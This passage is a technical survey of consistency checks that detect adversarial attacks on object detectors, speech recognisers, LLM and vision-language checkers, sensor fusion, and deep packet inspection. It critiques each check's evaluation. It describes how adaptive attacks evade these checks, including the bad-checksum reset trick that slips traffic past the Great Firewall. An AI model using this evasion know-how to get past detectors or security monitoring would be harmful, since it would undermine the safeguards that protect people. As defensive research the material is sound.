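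All the attacks used the multi-step Fast Gradient Sign Method, with each pixel value changed by at most 10. Yin and colleagues argue that the choice of attack method makes no difference to a check that receives only labels and positions, which is true if the methods produce the same list of objects. However, their attacks perturbed the whole image, not just the target, which may have disturbed other detections. A list with several errors should be easier to flag than a list with one.

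### What a check loses by reading only labels

When the detector calls a truck a bus, the object still looks like a truck. SCEME can use that mismatch, but SCENE-BERT can't, because it receives only the names of the detected objects. It also discards the detector's confidence in each name. In one unaltered photograph that SCENE-BERT wrongly flagged, a person lies on a cow and the detector also reports a boat. The boat gets a low score because cows and boats rarely or never appear together in the training data. The detector's confidence in the boat was only 0.36, but SCENE-BERT handles the word "boat" the same way whatever the confidence.

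In return, the defender can replace the detector without retraining the check, provided that the new detector reports the same categories. The check is also faster than SCEME because it examines a handful of objects instead of hundreds of regions. Its alarms are easy to explain because a person can see which word was out of place. Pixel noise can affect the language model only by changing the list. But the attacker only needs a list that looks ordinary, and can plan one in advance without access to the detector or the language model.

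The supplementary material shows two attacks that passed the check. In one, the detector labeled a person as a horse, which made the list "person, horse", a common pair. In the other, it labeled a keyboard next to a laptop as a second laptop. Both false labels happened to suit their surroundings, although neither attack was designed to evade the check.

The flagged cow and boat illustrate the opposite error. The training set contains a limited number of combinations, and the check cannot tell a new combination from one an attacker produced. The researchers suggest adding training sentences from ordinary text, which describes far more situations than the photographs do. That should reduce false alarms, but it would also make the model accept more combinations, including some an attacker could use.

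### Are plausible errors less harmful?

Yin and colleagues accept that SCENE-BERT cannot detect a bus relabelled as a car, but argue that such attacks are likely to do less damage. A self-driving car that mistakes a bus for a car will probably still avoid it. Relabelling a speed limit sign as a stop sign in the middle of a road could be disastrous, but that label is out of context.

The reply is convincing for buses and cars, because a driver treats both as large solid obstacles. But it works only if wrong labels that fit the scene make little difference to what the driver should do, and there is no general reason to expect that. For example, a speed limit of 80 fits a road about as well as a limit of 30, but mistaking one for the other changes how fast the driver should go.

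Hidden pedestrians are especially hard for this check to catch. Suppose that one person is crossing a street with several cars in view, and an attacker makes the detector miss the person. The remaining list contains only cars, which is normal for a street scene. The score may even rise, as it did when the elephant disappeared. Missing a pedestrian may be the most dangerous error a driving system can make. The ROC-AUC of 0.55 on COCO suggests that such failures aren't rare, since most hidden objects leave a plausible scene behind.

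An attacker chooses the error and needs only one that is both plausible and harmful, so it also doesn't help much if plausible errors are less harmful on average.

Having the language model predict which objects are missing would do little to repair the check, because most objects that would suit a scene are absent from it. A street without a pedestrian is normal, so an expected but absent pedestrian is weak evidence of an attack. Showing that the person was there requires evidence other than co-occurrence.

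### Adding earlier frames

Earlier video frames can supply that evidence. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2024) introduces HUDSON, which also works from the list of objects but describes it in text for a general-purpose language model. The description covers seven consecutive frames and includes each object's label, position and speed, plus the weather and road type. HUDSON prompts the model to look for three kinds of inconsistency: objects that don't suit the location, movements that don't match an object's speed or direction, and labels or objects that suddenly change or vanish. The model then picks a driving action, such as slowing down or changing lanes.

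The researchers ran 3,300 attacks in a driving simulator, each with four clean frames followed by three altered ones. GPT-4 reported an inconsistency in 83.27% of the attacks and chose a safe action in 86.36%. In these tests it noticed every removed pedestrian, vehicle and stop sign, while SCENE-BERT is weakest at detecting removed objects.

The reasons it gave explain the difference. Song and colleagues sorted the detections by the kind of inconsistency that GPT-4 named:

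| Attack | Sudden change between frames | Implausible movement | Out of place in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscategorisation | 449 | 0 | 251 |
| Object removed | 536 | 164 | 0 |
| Object added | 332 | 0 | 443 |

None of the 700 detections of object removal were based on the scene alone, but when the attack added an object, the scene was the most common reason for detection. SCENE-BERT's results show the same pattern, although SCENE-BERT is a much smaller model and was tested in a different way.

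The success with removed pedestrians therefore depends on having clean frames. Song and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot interfere until the perception system has started, so the car has several clean frames for comparison. In their example of a rainy school zone where the attack hides a pedestrian, GPT-4 chose a safe action when given four clean frames but an unsafe one when given only one. A pedestrian who wears an adversarial patch and steps out from behind a parked van might never appear in a clean frame.

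Changes that could happen naturally were harder to detect. When the attack moved a pedestrian's box into the car's path, GPT-4 reported an inconsistency only 25.2% of the time, perhaps because people do step into the road. Detecting a problem also did not always lead to the right action. GPT-4 flagged 90% of the false stop signs as suspect but avoided an unnecessary stop in only 13.33% of those tests. Stopping anyway is defensible because ignoring a genuine stop sign is so dangerous, but it lets an attacker stop the car even when the check flags the false sign.

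GPT-4 also flagged seven of 100 benign scenes. In two, a simulator bug had changed the identity numbers of vehicles. The other five were empty roads, which GPT-4 labeled unrealistic. Empty roads are ordinary, so these errors are more worrying than those involving the cow and the boat. SCENE-BERT learns what is normal from photographs like those it will check, whereas HUDSON relies on a general model's associations with driving.

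GPT-4's judgement also depends on the prompt. Without the driving instructions, it reported no inconsistency in any of 330 attacks and acted safely in only 48. With the instructions, it took 11.8 seconds on average to answer, during which a car at 43 km/h travels about 140 metres. Two smaller models, Llama and Gemma, answered in two to three seconds but detected fewer attacks (63.63% and 73.64%, respectively). Song and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, such as one that moves a box gradually enough to match the object's reported speed.

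### Models that look at the image

A vision-language model takes both images and text, so as a checker it could use the visual details that a list of labels omits. But asking such a model whether a scene makes sense is not enough. *DGM4+* (2025), which concerns manipulated news photographs whose subject does not belong in the background, found that the general-purpose model Qwen2-VL under-reported the inconsistency and that its answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. *SGS* (2025) reports the same bias on the same kind of image. It did better by having one model caption the subject and the background separately, then comparing the captions. This flagged 94.3% of inconsistent images, but the test set contained no consistent ones, so it could not measure false alarms.

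The models may well detect the conflict without using it in their answers. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) paired PASCAL VOC images with matching and mismatched captions, and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal values to tell the pairs apart. By the final layers these classifiers were almost always right, but the paper notes that this does not show the models use the information when they answer. *When Prompts Override Vision* found that vision-language models make more mistakes about an absent object when it usually occurs in that kind of scene. A checker with this weakness would tend to accept a false object that fits the scene, as SCENE-BERT does.

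Other systems look for the attack itself. An adversarial patch, a printed or pasted pattern that disrupts a detector, is often conspicuous. A patch that hides a pedestrian from the detector is still visible in the picture, so looking for the patch is another way to deal with hidden pedestrians.

*Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) compares each part of an image with a database of known patches, then shows a vision-language model the closest matches and asks whether the image contains a patch. Kazoom and colleagues tested four models on APRICOT, a set of 873 photographs of real scenes that each contain a printed patch. The models were right 45% to 63% of the time without worked examples in the prompt, depending on the model and patch size, and 88% to 98% of the time with four examples. Seeing similar patches evidently helped more than general knowledge of what belongs in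 a scene. The method is therefore closer to recognising known attacks than to checking context, and Kazoom and colleagues acknowledge that it needs a representative database.

*False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SATED, which uses no database and relies more on context. Its prompt describes patches in general terms, as small areas that differ in style from the image and are unrelated to its content. A version of Qwen2.5-VL scans the image for candidates, checks how each one relates to its surroundings, and rechecks any that seem to belong. Two other models then outline the remaining candidates and paint over them.

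In tests with three types of patch on photographs of pedestrians, SATED found 65% to 85% of the patches and made noticeable false detections in 1% to 5% of the images. An earlier defence, PAD, wrongly marked parts of 88% to 93% of the same images. For one type of patch, SATED raised the accuracy of the detector YOLOv8 from 68.5% to 90.6%, compared with 96.4% on clean images.

Context accounts for only part of this. Without the step that relates each candidate to its surroundings, the share of images with false detections rose from 0.35% to 1.74% for one patch and from 4.86% to 5.21% for another, and did not change for a third. The step clears regions that fit their surroundings well, whereas SCENE-BERT flags regions that fit badly, so a patch that looks like a poster on a wall or a print on a shirt might be harder to catch. Jing and colleagues state in one sentence that an adaptive attack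 they designed had almost no effect, but they do not describe the attack, so readers cannot judge how strong it was.

A checker that receives the image is exposed to whatever the attacker has put in it, so Song and colleagues chose text instead. Vision-language models may be harder to fool than ordinary networks. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) reports that under attack, the performance of vision-language models fine-tuned for driving fell by less than 8% on average, compared with 33% to 74% for ordinary networks. But attacks have begun to target these models. *PhysPatch* (2025) presents printable patches designed to mislead multimodal driving models and to transfer from one model to another. It uses a multimodal model to choose physically feasible places for the patches.

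In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) try to detect attacks on the vision-language model itself. They measure how strongly an image matches each of a large set of general descriptions. A small classifier then examines the pattern of matches, including how they relate to one another and how stable they remain when the image changes slightly. An attack may disturb the other matches even if the match with the chosen label looks normal. They test adaptive attacks that take the detector into account, and describe the pattern as a complementary signal.

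## Checking agreement between pixels, video frames, sound and sensors

SCEME and SCENE-BERT compare a label with its surroundings, so they must first learn which surroundings are usual. Another kind of check gets two answers about the same thing from different data and compares them. For example, a speech recogniser should transcribe the opening words of a recording in much the same way from half the recording as from all of it. This kind of check wouldn't flag a cow beside a boat just because the combination is rare. But it only tests whether the answers agree, so an attacker can evade it by making both wrong in the same way.

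### Overlapping patches of one image

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a label, such as "road" or "car". *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018) checks these labels by cutting two overlapping squares from a random place in the image and segmenting each one separately. Every pixel in the overlap then has two labels, which should match.

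The squares are 512 pixels wide, and the second is shifted 32 to 64 pixels from the first in each direction. The check measures agreement by mean intersection over union (mIOU). Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of overlap pixels labelled $i$ in the first square and $j$ in the second, and let $n$ be the number of categories:

$$\mathrm{mIOU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{n_{ii}}{\sum_j n_{ij} + \sum_j n_{ji} - n_{ii}}.$$

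Suppose the two squares overlap in 100 pixels. Of these, 50 are labeled road in both squares, 40 are labeled car in both, and 10 are labeled road in the first square and car in the second. The score is 50/60 for road and 40/50 for car, so the mean is 0.82. The check averages this mean over $K$ random pairs of squares and flags the image if the average is below the lowest value seen on benign images.

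A pixel's label depends on a wide area around it. An attacker tunes the perturbation to the whole image, so cropping removes part of what the false label relied on. Cropping a benign image changes labels mostly along the edges of objects.

Xiao and colleagues tested two attacks, DAG and Houdini, on street photographs. The attacks made the models output the outline of a Hello Kitty cartoon, a single colour or a street without cars. The ROC-AUC against Houdini was 0.92 to 0.97 with one pair of squares, depending on the model and target, and 1.00 with five or more pairs.

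They then designed an adaptive attack in which the attacker also picks $K$ random patches and optimises the perturbation so that the whole image and all of these patches give the false result. The ROC-AUC stayed close to 1. A simpler check, which compared the image with a blurred copy, did equally well against ordinary attacks, but its ROC-AUC fell as low as 0 against adaptive ones. A score of 0 means that the check rates every attack as less suspicious than every benign image.

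However, all these attacks replaced the segmentation of the whole scene, so each patch had to reproduce its own piece of the cartoon. An attacker who only wants to turn one pedestrian into road needs consistent labels on far fewer pixels, so the result may not hold there.

### Half a recording against the whole

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, applied a similar idea to speech recognition. Their check transcribes the first part of a clip, usually half, and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. It measures the difference using the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the length of the reference text.

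The speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribed one benign clip as text beginning "then good bye said the rats", and transcribed the first half alone as "then good bye said the raps". After an attack altered the clip, DeepSpeech transcribed the full version as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but the first half as "he goes cancer". DeepSpeech uses the sound before and after each moment to choose the text, and the attacker tuned the perturbation to the full clip, so DeepSpeech no longer produced the false sentence when half of the clip was missing.

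The check's ROC-AUC was 0.936 on clips from the Common Voice collection and 0.930 on clips from LibriSpeech. A neural network that Yang and colleagues trained directly on benign and altered clips reached only 0.712 and 0.645. The check also caught every example of CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in popular songs.

They tried three adaptive attacks, using 50 clips from each collection. The first perturbed only the opening part of the clip and succeeded 2% of the time. The second altered the two parts separately and joined them, but the joined clip no longer produced the false sentence. The third, the combination attack, minimised

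$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x+\delta,\, t) + \ell((x+\delta)_k,\, t_k)\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\ell$ is the recogniser's loss, $t$ is the false sentence, and the subscript $k$ marks the opening part of the clip or sentence. The constant $c$ weights the two losses against the size of the perturbation. The table gives the ROC-AUC based on word error rate.

| Cut points the attacker prepared for | Check cuts at 1/2 | Check cuts at 2/3 | Check cuts at random (0.2 to 0.8) |
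|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.957 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.653 | 0.785 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that the check resists adaptive attacks, but their figures support this only when the attacker doesn't know the cut point. If the attacker and defender both use a cut point of 1/2, the check performs about as well as guessing. Yang and colleagues also argued that the check is hard to attack because comparing two transcripts is not differentiable, so an attacker cannot follow a gradient through the comparison. The combination attack doesn't need that gradient, because it makes both transcripts match the false sentence, and the loss for each transcript has a gradient.

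The two failed attacks aren't evidence that the check works either. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running many attacks and scoring a defence by whichever attack works best on each input.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined the audio check and twelve other defences from leading machine-learning conferences. They circumvented all thirteen, although each defence's designers had tried to test it against adaptive attacks. They concluded that such tests are typically incomplete. Some of their attack strategies worked on several defences, but none would have been enough for all thirteen, so they argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be tuned to each defence.

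This overturns the claim that the audio check withstands an attacker who knows how it works. The check may still be useful against attackers who don't know about it.

### What random choices add

Choosing the cut at random raised the ROC-AUC from 0.607 to 0.889 against an attacker who had prepared for a cut at 1/2. When the attacker prepared for three cuts, the random check's ROC-AUC dropped to 0.785, even though most of its cuts were at other points. Yang and colleagues report that preparing for still more cuts weakened the attack. In another test, where the attacker and the defender both chose cuts at random, the ROC-AUC was about 0.87.

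When a defender chooses tests at random, an attacker can't predict which test will run but can still know the range of possible tests. The standard attack draws new random choices at every step of the optimisation to find a perturbation that works on average. This is difficult if each choice requires a different perturbation, and much easier if one perturbation works for most of them.

Xiao and colleagues credit the strength of their image check to the enormous number of possible patch pairs. That number is weak evidence, because patches a few pixels apart contain almost the same data. Their better evidence is that the adaptive attack failed even when the attacker used as many patches as the defender, whereas the audio check nearly collapsed when the attacker knew where the audio was cut. But the check's designers built that attack themselves, and evidence from such attacks failed in all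 thirteen cases that Tramèr and colleagues examined.

Random checks also take time. Fifty pairs of patches, the largest number that Xiao and colleagues used, require 100 extra segmentations per image. An attacker who can try repeatedly may also eventually pass by chance.

### Neighbouring frames in a video

In most videos, consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, slightly moved. AdvIT (Xiao et al., 2019) detects altered frames by testing whether they are consistent with their neighbours. It uses optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. Noise that an attacker computes for a single frame is unlikely to follow that motion.

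*PAT* (2021), which presents a rival detector, lists a 97% result for AdvIT on one of three kinds of attack. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) notes that AdvIT detects attacks but does not recover the correct label.

An adversarial patch is harder to detect because it can stay on an object and move with it, so the altered pixels follow the same motion as those around them. The PercepGuard paper, which presents a later check on how objects move, argues that such patches can preserve the optical flow and so evade AdvIT.

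Digital attacks can preserve smooth motion too. *ReToMe-VA* (2024) uses a generative video model to make small changes that stay consistent between frames, and it ranked first or second on all five measures of temporal quality in its comparison. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) instead makes the model's features for adjacent frames less alike, because this helps the attack transfer to other models. A temporal check should detect this attack more easily, so an attacker may have to choose between transferring well and passing the check.

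### Sound and lip movement

Some speech recognisers use both the sound and a video of the speaker's mouth. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2019) scores how well the two are synchronised. It hypothesises that attacks lower this score, and shows that the score can be used to detect them.

The altered clip probably still looks synchronised to a person because the changes are small. The score may drop because the perturbation disturbs the network that measures synchronisation, rather than because the words no longer match the lips. If so, an attacker who knows about the check could include the synchronisation score in the optimisation, as the combination attack did with the second transcript. Ordinary faults such as dubbing or a delayed soundtrack could also cause false alarms.

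### Does the object move like its label?

An object-tracking system gives each object a label and a path, usually by separate methods. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduces PercepGuard, which is designed to detect miscategorisation attacks by checking whether the label and the path agree. A pedestrian's bounding box, for example, is usually tall and narrow, and it moves differently from a car's.

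PercepGuard records the centre, height and width of the object's box in each frame. A recurrent network, which updates a stored summary as each new box arrives, predicts the object's category from the sequence. PercepGuard raises an alarm if the predicted category differs from the detector's label. The network never receives the pixels, so the check does not depend on how the attacker changed the label.

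Man and colleagues trained and tested the network on bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks in driving videos from the BDD100K dataset. It wrongly flagged 5% of benign objects. Five frames were enough, which they say takes 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But the videos had only five frames per second, so five frames covered about a second. These results don't show whether the network works as well on frames a thirtieth of a second apart, when objects have barely moved.

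The test attack used a patch to make the detector label a car as a person. PercepGuard detected at least 99.6% of the successful attacks when the attacker did not try to evade it. An adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the system then optimised one patch to change both the label and the shape of the bounding box. With the largest patch, which would cover the back of most cars, PercepGuard's detection rate dropped to 85.67%, and 12.55% of all attempts fooled the detector and passed PercepGuard's check.

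Man and colleagues explain how this can happen when one car follows another at 30 mph. The gap between them hardly changes, so the car in front seems to stand still in the camera image. To make it pass as a pedestrian, the attacker only has to make its box tall instead of wide, because a pedestrian could also seem to stand still if the camera car were stationary.

Man and colleagues therefore gave the network two more inputs, the speed of the camera car and the relative speed of the object. These help because a pedestrian, for example, cannot keep pace with a car at 30 mph. The detection rate against adaptive attacks was then 99.35%, and they credit the extra context for the improvement. But the earlier figure comes from real videos with five categories and the new one from a simulator with three, so some of the improvement may be due to an easier task.

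PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, some of them adaptive, in road trials with patches shown on a screen or by a projector. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) applies the same kind of check to disguised uncrewed vessels at sea.

### Does the object have the right parts?

An object's movement is poor evidence if the attacker also controls its path. In a tracker hijacking attack, the attacker moves an object's bounding box so that, for example, a car directly ahead seems to change lanes. The false path is normal for a car. A cooling-shrinking attack suppresses the tracker's output, so the road looks empty. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) report in *VOGUES* that PercepGuard and SCEME detected none of these attacks.

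VOGUES uses a pose-estimation network to find key points on each object, such as a person's head and limbs or a car's wheels and bumpers. It draws a box around each set of points and tries to pair it with exactly one tracked box of the same category. Paired boxes must have an intersection over union of at least 0.5.

If the attacker moves a pedestrian's box to the left, the limbs stay in their original place, outside any box, and the moved box contains none. If the attacker hides the pedestrian, the limbs also remain without a box. This gives VOGUES evidence of hiding attacks that SCENE-BERT lacks. But VOGUES cannot detect appearing attacks, because a realistic projection of a pedestrian has limbs too.

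On digital images and videos, VOGUES detected 99.49% of attacks on pedestrians and 100% of attacks on vehicles. These figures were identical for all four types of attack because none of them affected the pose network. In effect, the tests measured how reliably that network finds the parts of an unaltered object. In physical tests, VOGUES detected 95 of 101 attacks, and most of the six it missed involved distant vehicles in the dark.

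Muller and colleagues report false alarms in 1.78% of driving samples and 2.98% of surveillance samples. They also give a total of 3.29%, which cannot be the combined rate for the two sets because it is higher than both.

They compared four checks on attacks that caused stop signs to be misclassified as pedestrians. KEMLP, the only one not yet described, applies written rules about an object's attributes, such as that a stop sign must be octagonal.

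| Check | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 99% | 5% |
| VOGUES | 98.48% | 1.78% |
| KEMLP | 93.75% | 0% |
| SCEME | 81.67% | 8.33% |

Muller and colleagues attribute SCEME's result to scenes with few objects. This is surprising because Li and colleagues found that SCEME did best against miscategorisation on images with a single object. Wang and colleagues (2021) compared the answers of several expert models, an approach similar to KEMLP's. They worked on person re-identification, which matches images of the same person from different cameras.

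An adaptive attacker must fool the pose network as well as the tracker. To make this harder, VOGUES has a second network that learns how body parts normally move and flags impossible postures. Even so, a digital attacker with no limit on the perturbation always succeeded, though the perturbations were conspicuous, changing each pixel by an average of 127 out of a possible 255.

Muller and colleagues describe this as 49.9% stronger than a non-adaptive attack, but in their abstract they call it 30 times stronger than in earlier work. The figures seem to conflict, possibly because 49.9% is the average change itself as a share of the maximum, since 127 is close to 49.9% of 255.

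When the attacker could alter only surfaces that a projector could reach, about 85% of the adaptive attacks in a driving simulator still succeeded. In physical trials, VOGUES caught every adaptive attack that fooled the tracker, because the projector was too weak. Muller and colleagues estimate that a strong enough projector would cost about $13,000 for attacks at night and $375,000 for attacks in daylight. The physical result therefore depends largely on the cost of the projector. It is weaker evidence about printed patches, which, unlike projections, are easier to see in daylight.

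### Attacks on several sensors

A second sensor gives independent evidence only if the attacker cannot control it too. Man and colleagues tested this with the version of PercepGuard that uses speeds. It takes the relative speed from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and the car's own speed from sensors in the vehicle. They assumed an attacker who could alter several of these inputs at once and synchronise the changes exactly.

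| Sensors the attacker controls | Detector fooled | Detected, of those | Fooled and not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 88.76% | 99.35% | 0.6% |
| Camera and lidar | 89.90% | 97.88% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 90.47% | 85.26% | 13.33% |
| All three | 90.85% | 72.74% | 24.76% |

Controlling the lidar barely helps the attacker, because the camera already gives a rough idea of relative speed from how an approaching object's box grows. Falsifying the car's own speed does far more damage, because the boxes do not contain that information, but it is also harder, since the attacker must get within a few centimetres of the vehicle. The attacker could control more in these tests than in the adaptive tests of any other check in this section, and PercepGuard still caught nearly three quarters of the attacks that fooled the detector. But its designers again built the attack themselves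 and tested it only in simulation.

A system can also check lidar data against earlier lidar data. Attackers can fire laser pulses at the scanner to make it detect a car that isn't there. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) presents 3D-TC2, which predicts where objects should be from their earlier motion and compares the predictions with what the system detects. The paper reports a detection success rate of 98% and a recall of 91% for false cars, with the check running 41 times a second. Because the method relies on earlier motion, a false car that enters at the edge of the scene and moves smoothly should be harder to catch than one that appears suddenly.

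An attacker can make sensors disagree without falsifying any reading. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) concerns attacks on the timing between sensors. If the lidar data arrive a few frames late, the system combines the current camera image with old positions, and may miss objects, misplace them or report false ones. The protocol that synchronises clocks in many vehicle networks has no built-in cryptographic authentication. Each sensor's data are genuine, so they would pass a check for smooth motion. Comparing the sensors could reveal the delay only if objects have moved far enough in the meantime, so it would show little for a car standing at a junction.

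## Checking packet headers and TCP sequences

Network traffic, unlike the placement of a stop sign, has to follow written standards. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries much of the internet's data, specifies what a packet's header must contain and which packets may follow which. A check on traffic can therefore use these domain constraints as well as learned context. The attack also has a different target, usually a security device that follows fixed rules. The machine learning is in the check that protects the device.

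### How an inspection device and a server come to disagree

A packet has headers, which give its destination and its place in the connection, and a payload, which is the data it carries. Deep packet inspection (DPI) means examining payloads as they cross a network, for example to find malicious code or block a website. The *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes one DPI method that searches for known byte patterns and another that uses a parser to follow the protocol from state to state.

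The TCP standard defines 11 of these states, which track a connection through opening, use and closing. To open a connection, the client sends a SYN packet, the server replies with a SYN-ACK, and the client answers with an ACK. This handshake establishes the connection, and the two computers then exchange data. Every packet has a sequence number, which gives the position of its data in the stream, and the receiver accepts only data within a certain range of sequence numbers, called the window. Further packets close the connection in an orderly way, while a reset packet (RST) ends it at once.

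An inspection device has to track these states for many connections at once, and it sometimes reaches a different result from the computers at either end. *Fingerprinting Deep Packet Inspection Devices by Their Ambiguities* (Xue, Huremagic and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons. Many devices implement only part of the protocol, for instance by assuming a fixed header length instead of reading it. The standards leave some matters open, such as how much memory to reserve for fragments of a packet. The standards are also written in ordinary language, which programmers interpret differently. The weaknesses vary between products, and the paper cites measurements showing that at least 86.74% of the evasion strategies that work against one device fail against another.

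*You Do (Not) Belong Here* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a reset packet with a bad checksum. A checksum is a number that the sender computes from a packet's contents. The receiver recomputes it and discards the packet if the results differ, because the contents have probably changed on the way. In the attack, the client completes the handshake and then sends a reset with a wrong checksum. The server discards the reset and keeps the connection open. China's Great Firewall, a censorship system that uses DPI, doesn't verify the checksum, so it accepts the reset, treats the connection as finished and doesn't inspect what the client sends next.

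The same trick can get malicious code past a company's defences or a banned web page past a censor. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a detector for such packets could also expose people evading censorship.

The false reset is inconsistent in two ways. Its checksum doesn't match its contents, which violates what Zhu and colleagues call the intra-packet context, the relationships among the header fields of one packet. It also arrives right after the handshake, when the client would normally start sending data, and more packets follow it even though a reset should end the connection. This violates the inter-packet context, the relationships between the packets of a connection.

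### Cleaning the traffic instead

A defender who knows about the checksum trick can stop it without a learned model by placing a traffic normaliser, an idea from 2001, in front of the inspection device. The normaliser alters or drops packets according to fixed rules. If it drops every packet with a bad checksum, the false reset never reaches the device, so the device and the server again act on the same packets. This doesn't affect legitimate traffic, since the server would have discarded those packets anyway.

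Zhu and colleagues object that people have to write the rules by hand, that a correct rule can become wrong when the standards change, and that a normaliser changes traffic without reporting attacks. The first objection is the most serious, because programs can now search for evasion packets automatically. Geneva evolves them by random mutation, lib·erate searches for them systematically, and SymTCP analyses TCP code to find packets that the monitor and the receiving host would handle differently. A check that learns from benign traffic might catch a trick that nobody has described yet. But where a rule is known and exact, dropping packets that break it is more reliable than giving them an anomaly score.

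### Learning how packets follow one another

Zhu and colleagues built CLAP (Context Learning based Adversarial Protection), which shares several authors and much of its design with SCEME. CLAP combines gate values from a recurrent network with other features in a context profile, then tests the profile with an autoencoder trained only on benign data.

The recurrent network is a GRU that processes a connection's packets in order. For each packet, it receives 32 values from the headers, including the SYN and reset flags, the sequence number, several lengths, and whether the checksum is valid. It combines these values with a stored summary of the earlier packets to predict the connection's state after the current packet. Zhu and colleagues paired each of the 11 TCP states with a label for whether the packet fell inside the window, which gives 22 classes. To get training labels, they replayed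 recorded traffic through a Linux system they had modified to report its connection states.

The network predicted 99.5% of the states correctly on test data. However, only 15 of the 22 classes occur in those data, and more than half of the packets belong to one class, established and inside the window. The network was less accurate on rare classes, such as out-of-window packets in one of the closing states, where it was right about only 69% of 36 packets.

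CLAP doesn't use the predictions. The prediction task trains the gates to respond to relationships between packets, much as recognising objects shapes the gates in SCEME. The paper describes a large gate value as a sign that a particular earlier packet contributed greatly to the current prediction. That is too precise, because the gates receive the earlier packets as one combined summary. As in SCEME, the gate values are only an indirect record of context.

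### Relationships within a packet, and the length rule

The context profile contains the 32 header values, 64 gate values and a set of added features that make small contradictions easier to detect. The paper's text counts 15 added features, but its full list has 19, and only 19 fits the size of the autoencoder's input. Eighteen of them record whether a numerical field lies outside the range seen in the training data. The last one tests a rule about lengths:

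$$\text{payload} = \text{total length} - \text{IP header} - \text{TCP header}.$$

The IP header, which comes before the TCP header, handles addressing and gives the total length of the packet. A packet of 1,500 bytes with two headers of 20 bytes each must carry

$$1500 - 20 - 20 = 1460$$

bytes of payload. Suppose an attacker changes the stated total to 1,400 and leaves the rest alone. The rule now requires 1,360 bytes, but the packet carries 1,460. Each of these numbers is ordinary by itself, and an error of 100 bytes is small compared with the normal variation in packet lengths, so an autoencoder could easily miss it. The added feature changes from "true" to "false", which is much harder to miss.

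This is a domain constraint inside a learned check. It is effective, but someone had to know the rule and write it down, which weakens the claim that CLAP is fully automated. The same is true of the false reset, where CLAP receives the checksum's validity as an input and so doesn't have to learn how checksums work.

### From packets to a score for the connection

Each profile has 32 + 19 + 64 = 115 numbers. CLAP joins the profiles of three consecutive packets into a window of 345 numbers, and the autoencoder compresses the window to 40 numbers. CLAP measures the reconstruction error as an average absolute difference. A connection of $n$ packets has $n - 2$ overlapping windows and therefore $n - 2$ errors, $e_1$ to $e_{n-2}$. CLAP finds the window $p$ with the largest error and averages the five windows centred on it:

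$$S = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=p-2}^{p+2} e_i.$$

It flags the connection if $S$ exceeds a threshold.

In an invented example, a connection has ten packets and the sixth is the false reset. Three-packet windows give eight errors, which might be 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, **0.09**, **0.12**, **0.10**, 0.03 and 0.02, with the windows containing the reset in bold. The score is the average of the peak error and the two on either side of it, (0.02 + 0.09 + 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.03) / 5 = 0.072. If the peak were still 0.12 but those four neighbours were all 0.02, the score would be 0.04. Averaging therefore gives a higher score to the broad rise that a strange packet causes than to an isolated peak of the same height.

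Searching for a peak probably makes false alarms more common in long connections, just as SCENE-BERT's search for the least likely word does in crowded scenes.

### Results on simulated attacks

Zhu and colleagues took their traffic from MAWI, an archive of recordings from a backbone network in Japan. They used 31,198 connections for training and 6,424 for testing, all from one recording made in April 2020. To simulate 73 published evasion strategies, they added or altered packets in the recorded connections. They didn't run the simulated packets through an inspection device, so the experiment didn't confirm that the packets would have evaded one. They also assumed that the original recording contained no evasion attempts.

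They compared CLAP with a version without inter-packet context and with Kitsune, a general intrusion detector that also uses autoencoders. The first four columns of figures give the ROC-AUC. The last gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of benign connections the check flags equals the share of attacks it misses.

| Check | SymTCP strategies | lib·erate strategies | Geneva strategies | All 73 | Equal error rate, all 73 |
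|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 0.953 | 0.952 | 0.988 | 0.963 | 0.061 |
| Without inter-packet context | 0.829 | 0.805 | 0.913 | 0.846 | 0.198 |
| Kitsune | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.491 | 0.498 | 0.502 |

Inter-packet context appears to help a lot, since removing it more than triples the equal error rate. But the reduced version has no gate values, examines one packet at a time instead of three, and uses an autoencoder with three layers instead of CLAP's seven, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these changes. Showing the autoencoder three packets at once might alone account for much of the gain.

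Kitsune did no better than guessing. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its lack of context, but the missing relationships between packets can't fully explain it, because the reduced version of CLAP lacks them too and still scored 0.846. Kitsune may not use the header fields that these attacks change. Its result shows that a general intrusion detector can't replace a check for evasion, but Kitsune is a weak baseline for judging CLAP.

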